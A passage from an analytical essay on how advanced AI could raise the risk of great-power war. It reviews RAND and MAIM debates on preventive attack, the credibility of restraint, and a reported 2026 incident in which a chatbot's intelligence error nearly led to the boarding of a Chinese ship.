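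Their second point matters most here because it makes a technology shock to the nuclear balance easier to imagine. They calculate that an American land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying a hardened Soviet silo in 1985, and about a 74% chance of destroying a hardened silo by 2017. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance rose from 9% to 80%. Better sensors also made mobile missiles easier to find. AI could continue this trend without being anything like superintelligent.

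An 80% chance of destroying one silo is far from enough to disarm a country. If an attacker fired two such missiles at each of 100 silos, and their failures were independent, four silos would survive on average, and each could launch a missile at a city. Lieber and Press show why states would go on competing in a world with AI, and why a nuclear power might fear for its arsenal. But in the bargaining example, even a small chance of retaliation is enough to prevent war.

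### Preventive attack over AGI

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply the theory of preventive war to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They consider an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent such a monopoly. RAND's later report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

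Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in RAND's framework:

1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
2. how well an attack would work;
3. what it would cost;
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a peace on terms they couldn't accept.

The first three closely resemble parts of the worked example, and the fourth resembles Bas and Coe's finding about expected future wars. They also suggest why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more likely to attack than a state that was behind. It could use its AGI to help plan the attack and limit the retaliation, so it would expect force to be more effective and to bring it less harm. Its leaders would also have seen what the technology could do, so they would need less persuading that a rival's version was dangerous.

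RAND finds that the danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that this creates a dilemma for government advisers, since persuading leaders that AGI is enormously powerful might also make them more willing to attack.

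There is a little evidence that beliefs have this effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after an AGI had appeared. Those who thought it gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. This fits the theory, although participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice, and "more aggressive" need not mean military force.

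### Why the estimates differ

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to be much more willing to attack. They call their system of deterrence by sabotage *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme of estimates of preventive conflict and Burdette's work at the low extreme. Michael Mazarr of RAND, who criticises MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, helps clarify where the two sides disagree.

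| | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Mazarr |
|---|---|---|
| The shift in power | Huge. A state with sole possession could resemble the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. | Many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. |
| Whether an attack would work | Sabotage is relatively easy, from hacking to strikes on data centres. | Only nuclear weapons could hit hundreds of targets in the rival's homeland. |
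| When to attack | When a rival bids for a monopoly. | There is no obvious threshold, and intelligence would be unreliable. |
| Effect of threatening to attack | Rivals hold back, as they do under nuclear deterrence. | Each side watches the other for an excuse, and a mistake could start a war. |

In the worked example, the first row alone can determine whether war breaks out, because a shift spread over six periods left room for a deal and a sudden one didn't. Mazarr is confident that progress will be gradual, but this is a forecast about technology, and such forecasts have a mixed record. He also expects leaders to see that the change is gradual and be calmed by it. He says most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage, but he accepts that this could change if a clear threshold appeared.

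Mazarr is more convincing about large attacks than small ones. Destroying a country's AI industry would take a major war, but a few hackers might be enough to corrupt one training run. The damage might not last long enough to matter, since the rival could repair its systems and try again. A small attack carries little risk because it achieves little, so an attack big enough to stop a rival for years would again risk the destruction of a war between nuclear powers.

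Part of the disagreement is about how China and the United States would act short of war. Delaney divides the MAIM argument into three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will then threaten or carry out sabotage, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Suppose a supporter gives these claims probabilities of 60%, 60% and 90%, and a sceptic gives them 30%, 20% and 40%, with each probability assuming that the earlier claims are true.

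| | Supporter | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| China threatens or attempts sabotage | 36% | 6% |
| The United States then refuses to back down | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of a confrontation that neither side stops | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The supporter expects six times as many sabotage campaigns but the same number of confrontations. Someone who believes in MAIM can therefore predict a lot of sabotage and very little war. The word "low" causes a similar problem because Burdette and Demelash's summary gives no figure. An AI-focused analyst who regards a 3% chance of great-power war as alarmingly high might not disagree with them.

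### Ambiguity, perception and resilience

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Karl Mueller each emphasise a different part of the bargaining problem. Kreps worries about a murky period before AGI, mainly because of private information, which keeps the two sides from agreeing on the odds of winning. The more open race she favours would help with that, and she hopes AGI might improve prediction and so reduce misunderstandings. But openness doesn't solve a commitment problem. In the worked example, both sides know everything and still fight. Ambiguity might be safer than letting rivals see clearly that one of them is about to take a decisive lead.

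Mueller's emphasis on leaders' beliefs fits the model too, because the declining state acts on the odds it expects, even if they are wrong. He describes three ways to discourage an attack: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive. Threats to retaliate work badly against covert sabotage, which would be the easiest kind of attack, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

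This is one reason several RAND researchers favour resilience. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to survive an attack on its AI industry and to counter an adversary's new weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. RAND's report on preventive attack recommends dispersed, hardened and duplicated data centres, so that no single strike could stop a programme. In the bargaining model, this lowers the attacker's chance of success, but it could also worry a rival unsure what the protected computers are for.

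Arms control would address the source of the problem if both sides could verify it. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional agreements are poorly suited to AI, because its military and civilian uses are often identical and inspectors would have to look deep into military and economic secrets. This supports Bas and Coe's assumption that states can't simply agree to avoid the shift. But Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that dangers such as misuse, proliferation or AI systems pursuing the wrong goals could create conditions for cooperation.

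### Whether a leader can promise restraint

Patell and Guest address the commitment problem by asking how the United States could persuade its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling" them. They see two kinds of obstacle. First, a consequence that looks serious today, such as the embarrassment of breaking a public promise, might be trivial compared with what a dominant United States could gain. Second, a rival might trust the current president but still fear the next one, or fear how dominance would change any president.

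Patell and Guest therefore distinguish signals from what they call *foreclosure guarantees*, actions that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. Some of their other proposals are closer to existing policy. These include diplomacy, rules on who may use the most powerful systems, and instructions for AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. They concede that restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that only the United States will gain overwhelming power.

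Real rivals would be less certain, which makes restraint look more useful. Before attacking, a rival would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to trample others. In the worked example, if the shift would leave the declining state with nothing, the threshold for war drops from 19% to 11%. Suppose a rival gives the three beliefs probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%, each assuming the ones before it. The chance that all three are true is then 34%, which is above the threshold, so the rival attacks. If restraint reduced the last probability to 15%, the combined chance would fall to about 8%, and the rival would wait even if it didn't completely trust the United States.

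That calculation leaves out nuclear retaliation, so the real threshold should be higher. It also assumes that China could see American restraint. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers connected AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, to American state power. A White House promise might reassure China less if China thinks the companies' plans are the government's plans, or that the government can't control the companies.

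### Accidents in a crisis

AI could also contribute to a war that nobody planned. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but that arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines could make people more likely to go to war. A possible example of miscalculation came to light in September 2026. Sam Biddle's Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) took the example from a CNN report that relied on unnamed sources.

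Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays a CNN report, says that in the spring, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the mistake.

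CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The other articles about the incident all repeat CNN, so they don't independently confirm its account. The claim that the incident "almost started a war" comes from one source. Sam Biddle writes that it could have led to human extinction, which would have required China to fight over one ship and the fighting to become nuclear.

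Similar mistakes have happened without AI. In 1993 American officials claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had identified the wrong building. China protested angrily both times but did not use force. False reports about Chinese ships are therefore much more common than wars with China. However, a boarding in the middle of a war might have been harder to contain than the inspection of the *Yinhe*.

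The way the analyst used AI is more worrying than the chatbot's mistake. Putting the conclusion into the usual format made it look like ordinary intelligence, so readers had less reason to question it. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that, according to intelligence experts CNN consulted, the US government has no single standard for checking what these tools produce. The Pentagon is trying to give about three million people access to AI. Wider use could mean more such incidents, and small risks add up, as they did with the false alarms of the Cold War. But better checking could prevent some incidents, and AI could catch errors that people miss, so the total could rise or fall.

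Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that research on AI and war has paid too little attention to smaller wars that draw in great powers. They multiply the rate of such wars by the chances that great powers join opposite sides, that the fighting escalates and that nobody calms it down. By their count, no Cold War proxy conflict led to a full war between the superpowers, partly because leaders had hours to decide and ways of talking to each other. AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide and fill their communications with false information. They judge whether the risk is likely to rise, but not by how much. These dangers don't require AGI or a shift in the balance of power, so they raise *w0* as well as *w1*.
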